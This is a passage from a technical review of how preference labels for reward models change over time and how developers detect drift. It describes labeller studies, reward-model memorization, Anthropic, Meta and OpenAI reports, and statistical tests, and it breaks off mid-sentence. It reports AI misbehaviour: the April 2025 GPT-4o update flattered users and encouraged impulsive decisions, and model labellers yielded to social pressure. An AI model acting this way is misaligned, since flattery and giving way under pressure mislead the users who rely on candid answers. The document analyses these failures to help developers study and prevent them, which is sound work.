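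Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each read about 20 pairs of answers, chose the better answer in each pair and then justified the choice on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. The page didn't show the other answer or say whether they had chosen A or B.

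Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2 to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some people may have noticed without saying so. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't reported a swap during the task. Some of the written justifications also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. Wu points out that this makes little difference to a developer, who receives the same label whether a labeller missed a mistake or noticed it and kept quiet.

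This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so an ordinary labelling system would have recorded the original choices. The page with the swapped answer also tested memory more than judgement, because people had to recall which of two unfamiliar passages they had just preferred. Someone with a stable preference could fail this test and still choose the same answer if they saw both again.

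The result is more worrying for quality control, because asking labellers to justify a label will probably not reveal that they clicked the wrong button or that a bug reversed the record. They may instead give a plausible explanation for the wrong label. In Wu's study, the justifications for missed swaps did not differ in length or timing from the genuine ones. Showing both answers again and asking for a second choice would be a better check.

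Using language models as labellers instead of people brings related problems. Wu asked 15 models to compare answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their first response, so they could look up their choice. When Wu had them give only a label in the first turn, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always corrected the claim.

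Social pressure swayed models much more than calm misinformation did. When Wu correctly restated a model's choice but pressed the model to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. An automated labeller with this weakness could produce consistent labels that still depend heavily on how the developer words the request.

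### Measuring what a reward model memorizes

Agreement rates and label audits look at the data alone. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, look instead at what the reward model takes from it, using a measure called counterfactual memorization. For each preference pair it is

average P(recorded preference), pair in training − average P(recorded preference), pair held out.

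P is the probability the reward model gives the recorded preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. If P averages 90% when the pair is in the training data and 88% when it isn't, the model could have learned almost everything about the pair from other data. If the averages are 90% and 40%, the model gets the pair right only because it was trained on that pair. The difference can also be small because P is low in both cases, so Verhoeven and colleagues also report the two averages separately.

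Verhoeven and colleagues used two data sets with unusually detailed information about the labellers. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who scored answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four answers from a single model. Their study used a balanced, English-language part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000 pairs from some 770 people in India and the United States.

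For each data set, the researchers trained 25 reward models of the same kind, each on a different subset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept each person's choices together when forming the subsets, so a model predicting someone's held-out choices had never trained on any of that person's other choices. They started from Llama-3.2-1B and trained added weights equal to about 2% of its parameters.

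The researchers trained the models for three passes, although the models did best on validation data after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers trained longer to study memorization, and a developer who stops after one pass should see less memorization.

The researchers trained a small network to predict the models' memorization of each pair from features such as the difference in length, the source of each answer and the person's age. They then used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. For training fit, they explained 56% and 63% of the variation, respectively.

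### Memorizing the clear pairs

The strength of the labeller's preference was one of the best predictors of how well the models fitted a pair in training, but it was much less useful for predicting how well they did on the same pair when it was held out. The models became very confident about clear preferences they had seen, and that confidence generalised poorly to equally clear preferences from new people.

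Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. They argue that an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. Memorizing makes sense when the choice in a close pair depends on a subtle fact, but when it depends on taste, the model would learn one person's choice that another person is almost as likely to reverse.

The training method may explain part of the pattern on PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues included the strength of each PRISM preference in the loss, following a method from Llama 2 that trains for a wider score gap on clearer pairs. This can't explain the whole pattern, because a similar one appeared on Community Alignment, where people didn't rate the strength of their preferences. The researchers instead estimated strength from how much different people agreed on the same prompt.

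### Memorizing where the data came from

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each answer. Nobody gave the reward models this information, so they must have inferred it from the answers' style. It was a useful cue, because people's ratings and the reward models' scores ranked the 21 language models similarly (rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). But when someone preferred an answer from a generally unpopular model, the reward models often predicted that choice badly unless it was in their training data.

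A shortcut like this can fail under input shift. If a new language model writes better answers in the style of an older, unpopular one, the reward model may score them too low, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Testing on random held-out pairs from the original 21 models would not reveal the problem.

In Community Alignment, which has only one source of answers, the labellers' characteristics mattered more. The most important was having at most a secondary education, a group that supplied about 22% of the pairs. The reward models fitted this group's preferences less well than other people's even in training, and did worse still when the group was held out. In the regression, belonging to the group had an effect of −0.59 on training fit and −0.82 on held-out predictions, measured on the regression's own scale rather than in percentage points.

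Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of the group came from a second recruitment wave, which Community Alignment added to include more people with less education. That wave made up 13% of the labellers, or about 100 people.

| Education | Share of all labellers, first wave | Share of all labellers, second wave |
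|---|---|---|
| At most secondary | 2% | 13% |
| Some post-secondary | 6% | 1% |
| Post-secondary graduate | 42% | 0% |
| Some or complete graduate degree | 37% | 0% |

Because education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, the data can't show which of them matters. People with less education may prefer different answers, or the recruiters may have used another channel or changed something about the task between waves. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized a trait of these users through their prompts and preferences, but they stress that their results are associations and don't establish a cause. The estimates are also noisy because there are only five held-out models per pair.

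This is still one of the more useful findings for a developer who collects labels in batches. Because the second wave brought in different people, it is evidence that a change of labellers can make part of a data set hard to predict, but not that anyone changed their mind. A test comparing early labels with late ones would probably detect a difference, which a developer could easily misread as preference drift. Son and colleagues' time-weighted loss would then give the second wave more influence simply because it came later.

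Overall accuracy could easily hide the problem. Verhoeven and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69% for Community Alignment. A model with hypothetical accuracies of 72% on most people's pairs and 58% on this group's would have the same overall accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on whole groups of users, or on answers from language models, that were absent from training.

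### Rules of thumb and their exceptions

On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple features. They tended to favour longer and more complex answers, and answers that complied with the request. They learned many of the exceptions individually during training. When someone preferred a short answer to a long one, or a refusal to a compliant answer, the models often ranked the pair correctly only after training on it.

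Verhoeven and colleagues checked this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns its own set of features and describes each pair using a few of them. On PRISM, pairs that the models predicted well in both conditions tended to involve long, neutral answers that did what the user asked. In the most heavily memorized pairs, the preferred answer was often brief, sometimes a single word. Some pairs with middling results in both conditions were about politically charged topics, on which people could reasonably prefer different answers.

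This suggests how a reward model can look accurate during training and then encourage padding. The memorized exceptions are tied to particular prompts and answers, so when a language model produces new answers, fewer exceptions apply and the general rule that longer is better has more influence. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't train a language model against these reward models, so they didn't test whether this happens.

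The main patterns also appeared in a smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This model memorized slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter model and was little better on unseen pairs. Much larger reward models might behave differently.

### When data sets disagree

Differences between groups of labellers grow when developers combine data sets. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to describe what people preferred in seven data sets. For each one, the method identifies how the answers in a pair differ and which of those differences predict people's choices. The distinction matters because a data set can't show whether people like jokes if none of its answers contain any.

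Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured jokes and an informal tone, whereas the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. People asked to choose the less harmful answer would favour many of the same refusals.

The proportions matter a great deal when developers mix such sources. If a developer adds a large batch of LMArena votes to an older safety data set, the average preference in the training data will move towards compliance even though nobody has changed their mind. If the data were analysed by date, this would look like an abrupt change in preferences.

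Movva and colleagues found harmful examples in the LMArena data and relabelled them, which improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Many of the original votes probably recorded what the voters wanted, so relabelling them replaced the voters' preferences with the developer's rather than correcting for noise, as the methods in earlier sections do. On Community Alignment, the researchers also gave each annotator separate weights for subjective features, which improved predictions of the annotators' choices.

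Readable descriptions make such conflicts easier to find, but they depend on details of the method. Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing Movva and colleagues' features when they used a different model to represent each answer numerically. Many of the features they obtained overlapped so much that their descriptions were nearly identical. A developer should therefore check an apparent conflict by reading some of the answer pairs it is based on.

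### Have the same people changed their minds?

A study has to compare the same people's choices on the same pairs at different times to show preference drift in the strict sense. Neither Wu nor Verhoeven and colleagues did this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "annotator drift" as a common problem and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits, but does not report how large the drift is.

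Keswani and colleagues' kidney-allocation study comes closer to measuring drift in preferences, because it repeated some pairs over several sessions. But people also contradict themselves when they answer carelessly, and distinguishing carelessness from drift requires repeating pairs at both short and long intervals.

Suppose a labeller makes independent errors at rate e, and their real preference reverses on a share d of pairs between two sessions. Their two sets of answers then agree at the rate

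½ + ½(1 − 2e)²(1 − 2d).

Developers can estimate e from repeats within one session, where d should be close to zero. If people agree with themselves on 80% of same-day repeats and 74% of repeats a month later, dividing 0.48 by 0.60 gives 1 − 2d = 0.8, so about 10% of preferences have reversed. Without the same-day repeats, a developer might attribute all of the changed answers (26%) to drift, or all of them to carelessness. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers, which is more plausible after a month than after ten minutes.

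There is also evidence that asking people for their preferences can change them. Wu cites experiments in which people who chose a face and then accepted a different one swapped in as their choice carried the new preference into later choices. In others, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Wu also cites studies in which small changes in wording or display altered annotators' preferences. If the same applies to language-model answers, a new labelling interface could produce apparent drift, some of which might be a real change in preference caused by the interface.

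Public votes on language models have dates and arrive in large numbers, but changes in taste are hard to isolate in them because the voters, prompts and models all change over the same period. Few voters compare exactly the same two answers twice. A model's rank could fall because tastes have changed, because different people are voting or because its new competitors are better.

Rankings can also change when very few votes are removed. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and found that removing just two of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. This is a worst case, because they chose the two votes for their effect, and removing two at random would almost never matter. Such a change is possible when the top models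 are nearly tied, and it doesn't mean that the whole ranking is fragile. But a change of leader from one month to the next is very weak evidence that people's preferences have changed.

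## What developers report from systems in use

Companies that train language models have far more timestamped preference data than outside researchers can obtain, and a few have described how their data changed as they collected it. They have published some useful counts and at least one controlled comparison, but their explanations for the changes are mostly the judgements of the people involved. None of the accounts below shows the same raters reversing their choices on the same answers.

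### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered comparisons in three stages. Crowdworkers first compared answers from a lightly adapted language model, then answers that an early reward model had picked by best-of-n selection, usually from 16 candidates. In the last stage, which lasted about five weeks, the answers came mostly from models trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated roughly every week. For each update, it added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them and trained a new policy against that reward model. This process produced HH-RLHF, which researchers often treat as one fixed data set.

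| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted language model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n selection | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Weekly reinforcement learning models | 22,000 | none | 67% |

Anthropic updated so often because its reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. A policy trained to score highly produces answers in that range, so labelling those answers supplies the missing examples.

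The reward model in the table had trained on all three kinds of data, so its falling accuracy isn't a sign of it going out of date. Bai and colleagues attribute the fall to good answers being harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this could explain all of it. If every pair had the same true score difference, a perfect model would be right 74% of the time at a difference of 1.05 and 67% of the time at 0.71. Even a perfect reward model's accuracy would therefore fall this much if the answers were about a third closer in quality.

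A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the newer data helped. Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another using about 15,000 from each of the three stages, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and since the two datasets were about the same size, the benefit did not come from having more data. It may not have come entirely from the newer models' answers, because the crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of the workers improved. At one point about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so a few workers joining or leaving could have affected it.

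Bai and colleagues also found that the reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the later policies. During training, it had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had begun, but the crowdworkers talked to the new policies from the start. When Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a large part of the overestimate disappeared. Since the same reward model scored both sets, this is a fairly clean measurement of the effect of input shift.

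The evidence for preference drift is weak. The gaps between Anthropic's basic models were smaller than in an earlier test. Bai and colleagues think the main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that crowdworkers' expectations may have changed after weeks of talking to better models.

### Fourteen batches for Llama 2

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for every batch, some of which appear below. Tokens are words or parts of words.

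| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Tokens per answer | Tokens per answer and preceding dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 | 724 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 256 | 906 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 | 1,008 |

Answers became over 60% longer, which is a problem for a reward model that has learned to use length as a cue. The batches also grew, which gave recent data more influence without anyone having to choose a discount rate. When the last batch arrived, the average comparison was 3.7 weeks old. With equal batches, it would have been 6.5 weeks old.

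Meta gathered new comparisons on its latest models before each round of tuning. Touvron and colleagues explain that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a model it hasn't seen, but they cite earlier work for this and give no figure for the loss. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, measured a similar loss in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Accuracy fell on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers, and it fell more on unfamiliar answers. This supports Meta's reasoning, though it doesn't show how much accuracy Meta would have lost by skipping a week of new comparisons.

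Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that Meta's annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share they rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models, which leave annotators choosing between two good answers.

A shift toward pairs that are closer in quality would by itself lower a reward model's measured accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness model ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs correctly, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the near-ties. Suppose an early batch contained equal numbers of all four, and a late batch contained 10%, 20%, 35% and 35%, in the same order. The model would score 66% on the early batch and 62% on the late one, even if its accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same. A developer who tracks only average accuracy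 could easily mistake this drop for drift.

Meta also deliberately had annotators start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The reward models gave later batches lower scores, which suggests that the prompts had become harder. Meanwhile, Meta kept adding annotators, and the existing ones became more practised.

Relying only on the latest material also caused a problem. For its first few rounds of tuning, Meta trained each new chat model on the best answers from the model just before it, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all the earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem, though they don't give figures.

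### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its main account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape how the models behave. One update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

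OpenAI's account gives no weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer starts with a total reward 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 towards flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6, so testing each change separately would show the candid answer ahead every time. With any two, it leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

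Several checks failed to stop the release:

- OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user results were positive.

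The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them and also do well on that measure in the test.

OpenAI first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some users an optional early trial. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These were plans, so they don't show whether the new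 process works better.

This episode happened mostly because OpenAI added a signal to the reward, not because preferences drifted. Users may have liked flattery just as much the year before. The methods described earlier would have done little to help. The clicks accurately recorded what users liked at the time, so correcting for random flips would have strengthened the preference for flattery, and giving recent clicks more weight would have kept the same bias.

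OpenAI says that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". It gives no numbers for this input shift. The shift may have made flattery more dangerous, but OpenAI doesn't claim that it caused the flattery. The fresher data could also have brought in newer preferences, but OpenAI doesn't describe what the data contained.

### When the rules for raters change

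Developers can also make old labels wrong by changing their own policies. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) write that human data for model safety can become outdated when guidelines change to keep up with more capable models or new user behaviour. However, they list this as a general challenge of human feedback and don't say how many labels it affects.

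In OpenAI's example of a labelling failure, the instructions were too vague from the start. When ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. Unlike outdated labels, these never matched what OpenAI wanted, but the remedy is still to relabel the data or collect more.

Mu and colleagues avoid much of this work by keeping the safety rules out of the preference data. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

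reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

The reward model learns only from comparisons of helpfulness, on prompts that don't ask for anything unsafe. Mu and colleagues fit the weights w to synthetic answers, which they generate to be better or worse under the policy. If the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the statements, generate new answers and refit the weights without changing the helpfulness comparisons. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the instructions for the grading model.

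On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. These scores are for one simplified policy, so they measure how well the method follows a set of rules, not how much work it takes to adapt it to new ones. The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest one that Mu and colleagues tried judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%. The helpfulness comparisons still go out of date if a developer changes its mind about what makes an ordinary answer helpful.

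More recent reporting suggests that guidelines for ChatGPT's raters change often. According to Báo Gia Lai, a Vietnamese newspaper summarizing an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, raters read users' requests and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. They are supposed to mark down mechanical prose, unsuitable emoji, excessive flattery and claims to human feelings. One rater in North America said the guidelines changed frequently and sometimes contained demands that were hard to reconcile. This single account doesn't show how many scores changed as a result.

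A new rating rule usually makes only some of the old labels wrong. Suppose a rater gave a flattering answer 6 and a plain one 5, and a new rule takes two points off for flattery. The flattering answer now gets 4, so the preference reverses. If neither answer flatters the user, or both do to the same degree, the order stays the same. A developer who knows the new rule can therefore search for the affected pairs and relabel only those. Discounting every label by its age, as NS-DPO does, would also lose information from pairs the rule didn't affect.

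### Learning from live conversations

Developers use live conversations in two ways. In the GPT-4o update, users' own clicks became part of the reward, a method that follows what users like, including flattery. In the work that 404 Media described, users supplied the prompts, which kept the training up to date with what they asked about, but paid raters judged the answers by the company's rules.

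The second method seems to be common. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that contract workers help improve Meta's chatbots by reviewing people's conversations with them. A freelancer on Outlier, a platform for such work, told Nieman Lab that she uses a rubric to rate real, anonymized chats from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT. A Guardian article quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes contract raters checking the answers of each new version of Google's models. It also mentions that Google used to hire raters through the firm Appen, so the raters can change along with the model.

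Data-sharing settings also affect whose conversations developers see. Báo Gia Lai reports that OpenAI may use chats for training by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, unless the user opts out, but not on the Enterprise, Business and Edu plans. If many people opted out after a news story about privacy, the mix of prompts available for training could change even if nobody used ChatGPT differently.

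### Why these reports cannot isolate drift

In each of the best-documented cases, several things changed over the same period.

| Case | Answers | Prompts | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Newer models, updated weekly | New conversations with each model | Changing pool of crowdworkers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Newer models | Deliberately harder | More annotators, with more practice |
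| GPT-4o, 2025 | Updated model | More requests for personal advice | User clicks added to the reward |

When the models, raters and rules all change together, a difference between an early batch of labels and a late one could come from any of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because every early label still combines the old models with the old raters and the old rules. The controlled experiments in earlier sections could separate the causes because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

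A developer could do something similar by having raters relabel a sample of old pairs. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 60% of pairs in January and 45% in June, after the developer had changed the model, the prompts, the guidelines and some of the raters. In June, the current raters relabel a sample of the January pairs under the January guidelines and prefer the longer answer in 57% of them. They then relabel a similar sample of January pairs under the June guidelines and prefer the longer answer in 50%. Of the 15-point fall, 3 points come from the raters, 7 from the guidelines and 5 from the new prompts and answers. The 3 points could reflect staff turnover rather than changed minds, unless the same people label the pairs both times.

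## Tests that detect change over time

If a developer's labels have dates, the simplest way to look for change is to test a reward model on labels newer than those it was trained on. Statistical tests have a known false-alarm rate, and some can estimate when a change happened. But most can be triggered by several kinds of change, so after an alarm the developer usually needs new labels for old pairs to find the cause.

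### Testing on newer labels

A random split hides drift because it mixes labels from different periods. To detect drift, the developer has to train the reward model on labels up to a cutoff date and test it on later ones. Repeating this for several cutoff dates gives a table of results.

Suppose a developer collects the same number of labels in each of four quarters. At first, 80% of people agree on the better answer for each kind of answer pair. At the start of the third quarter, opinion reverses on 30% of the kinds, so only 20% of people still prefer the answer most people preferred before. The table shows the accuracy of a model that perfectly learns the majority view in its training labels.

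| Trained on | Random held-out pairs from the same quarters | Q2 labels | Q3 labels | Q4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 80% | 80% | 62% | 62% |
| Q1 and Q2 | 80% | – | 62% | 62% |
| Q1 to Q3 | 74% | – | – | 62% |

After three quarters, the random split gives an accuracy of 74%, but the model gets only 62% of the next quarter's labels right.

Scores can fall along a row even if preferences haven't changed, because the later pairs may be harder, as they were for Anthropic and Meta. To check, the developer can train a second model on the third quarter alone and test it on the fourth. If the fourth quarter's pairs were simply harder, this model would do about as badly as an older one, but in this example it scores 80%. Both models need the same number of training pairs, or the comparison will also measure the effect of more data.

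### How many pairs a comparison needs

Each figure in such a table is an estimate with some random error. Suppose a reward model's agreement with fresh labels falls from 70% to 65%. The number of pairs needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's power). Detecting a fall half as large requires about 5,400 pairs per period, while detecting the 18-point fall in the table requires fewer than 100.

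Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simpler rule for testing whether people prefer one model to another. At 90% power, the test needs about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance from an even split, so detecting a 55% majority takes about 1,050. Comparing two periods takes more because both rates are uncertain. Detecting the fall from 70% to 65% at the same power takes about 1,840 pairs in each period. Lee argues that inconclusive comparisons often reflect too few judgements rather than equally good models. A drift test that detects no change may also have used too few judgements.

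Lee also proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of allocating judgements helps much. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, a small pilot can find them and greatly reduce the labelling needed. Drift may often be concentrated, because a new guideline usually affects only some answers. Suppose agreement falls from 70% to 50% on one topic that makes up a tenth of the prompts. Overall agreement falls by only 2 points, which takes about 8,400 pairs per period to detect. Testing ten topics separately takes about 150 pairs per topic, or 1,500 per period, even with the significance level tightened to 0.5% to allow for ten tests.

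Repeated testing also needs a correction for false alarms. A developer who tests once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no change.

These formulas also assume independent labels, which is rarely true. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured a trend in votes on Chatbot Arena. The trend's standard error was 0.07 points a month after accounting only for correlation between votes on the same two models, and 0.18 after also accounting for events that affected every vote in a given week. Ignoring those events would have overstated the effective sample size more than sixfold.

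### Training a classifier to tell old pairs from new

Accuracy tables need a reward model and only register changes that affect its errors. A two-sample test asks more generally whether two sets of data came from the same source. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses an ordinary classifier. For preference data, it works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of old and new pairs, and mark each pair "old" or "new".
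2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier to predict whether a pair is old or new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the expected result if nothing has changed.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on n test pairs varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, and accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% needs about 620 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a change, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula. It also needs enough training pairs to reach that accuracy. In their experiments, a small neural network distinguished conference papers on different subjects in every run, using between 138 and 394 test papers.

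If the classifier gets only the prompts and answers, it can detect input shift but not preference drift. If it also gets the preference label, it can detect either, but high accuracy doesn't show which one occurred.

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) describes a way to hold the inputs fixed. To apply it to preferences, a developer copies each new pair and gives the copy an artificial label, drawn at random from the old reward model's predicted probabilities. A classifier then tries to tell the real labels from the artificial ones. Both sets contain the same prompts and answers, so they can differ only in their labels. If the reward model predicts that 80% of people prefer A but only 60% now do, the best possible classifier is right 60% of the time.

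A high accuracy here means that the reward model's predictions don't fit the labels, but the model may never have been right about prompts like these. Running the same test on held-out pairs from the old period helps to rule that out. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) develops another approach that uses density ratios, which measure how much more common each kind of input is in one period than in the other. The developer can use these ratios to reweight the old pairs to resemble the new ones before comparing the labels. This can't work for prompts unlike anything in the old data.

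Classifier tests have practical drawbacks. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that they lose power because they can't use the whole sample for testing and because accuracy is a coarse measure. A correct guess made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99%. With a very large sample, however, the test picks up trivial changes. With 100,000 test pairs, even 50.3% accuracy is statistically significant, and a new habit of using bullet points could easily produce it. The accuracy itself and the pairs on which the classifier is most confident are more useful than significance alone. Reading those pairs may reveal, for example, that the classifier has learned to recognize a new wave of recruits, as in the Community Alignment data.

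### Comparing two periods with a kernel

Kernel tests compare the periods without training a classifier. The developer represents each pair as a list of numbers and chooses a kernel, which is a formula for the similarity between two such lists. The usual statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity between two old pairs, plus the average similarity between two new pairs, minus twice the average similarity between an old pair and a new one.

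If similarity averages 0.60 within each period and 0.50 between them, MMD² is 0.20. With no change, it should be close to zero.

To control false alarms, the developer shuffles the dates many times, recalculates MMD² each time and reports a change only if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If labels arrive in batches from the same people, the developer has to shuffle whole batches, because shuffling single labels would make ordinary differences between labellers look like change over time.

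When the developer runs this test on embeddings of the prompt and answers, it checks for input shift. If the developer instead uses the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, the test can also respond to preference drift. For example, if people switch from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, the part of this difference that reflects length will change sign. But a change in the mix of answers can also alter these differences.

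Kernel tests can use every pair for testing, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that someone has to choose the representation in advance and that the result is in units that are hard to interpret. The tests are also slow on large samples, since 10,000 pairs from each period require about 200 million similarity calculations. A faster version uses far fewer calculations but has less statistical power. In a test on photographs of facial expressions, it detected the difference in 58% of runs, compared with 100% for the full version and 99.7% for the neural classifier.

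### Watching errors as labels arrive

These tests compare two fixed periods, but a developer who receives labels continuously may want an alarm soon after a change. The usual approach is to freeze a reward model, have it predict each new label and monitor its errors.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S. To watch for a rise in a reward model's error rate from 30% to 40%, the developer adds log(0.40/0.30) = 0.2877 to S after each error and subtracts log(0.70/0.60) = 0.1542 after each correct prediction. If S would fall below zero, the developer resets it to zero. The test signals a change when S reaches a chosen threshold, such as 5.

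At a 30% error rate, S tends to fall, so it stays near zero. At 40%, it rises by an average of

0.4 × 0.2877 − 0.6 × 0.1542 ≈ 0.0226

per pair, so reaching 5 takes about 5 / 0.0226, or 220 pairs. This simple estimate is slightly pessimistic, because it ignores the floor at zero. Allowing for the floor gives about 190.

The alarm level controls how often false alarms occur. At level 5, they occur roughly once every 8,000 pairs if the error rate stays at 30%. Raising the level to 7 makes them about eight times rarer and adds only about 90 pairs to the detection delay. But these figures depend on knowing the normal error rate. If it is actually 33%, false alarms occur about once every 1,400 pairs at level 5. The order of the labels can also cause a false alarm, for example when a batch happens to start with its hardest prompts.

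ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, doesn't need a normal error rate or an expected size of change. It keeps a window of recent errors and repeatedly checks every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. With n₀ errors and correct predictions in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, the basic version uses the threshold

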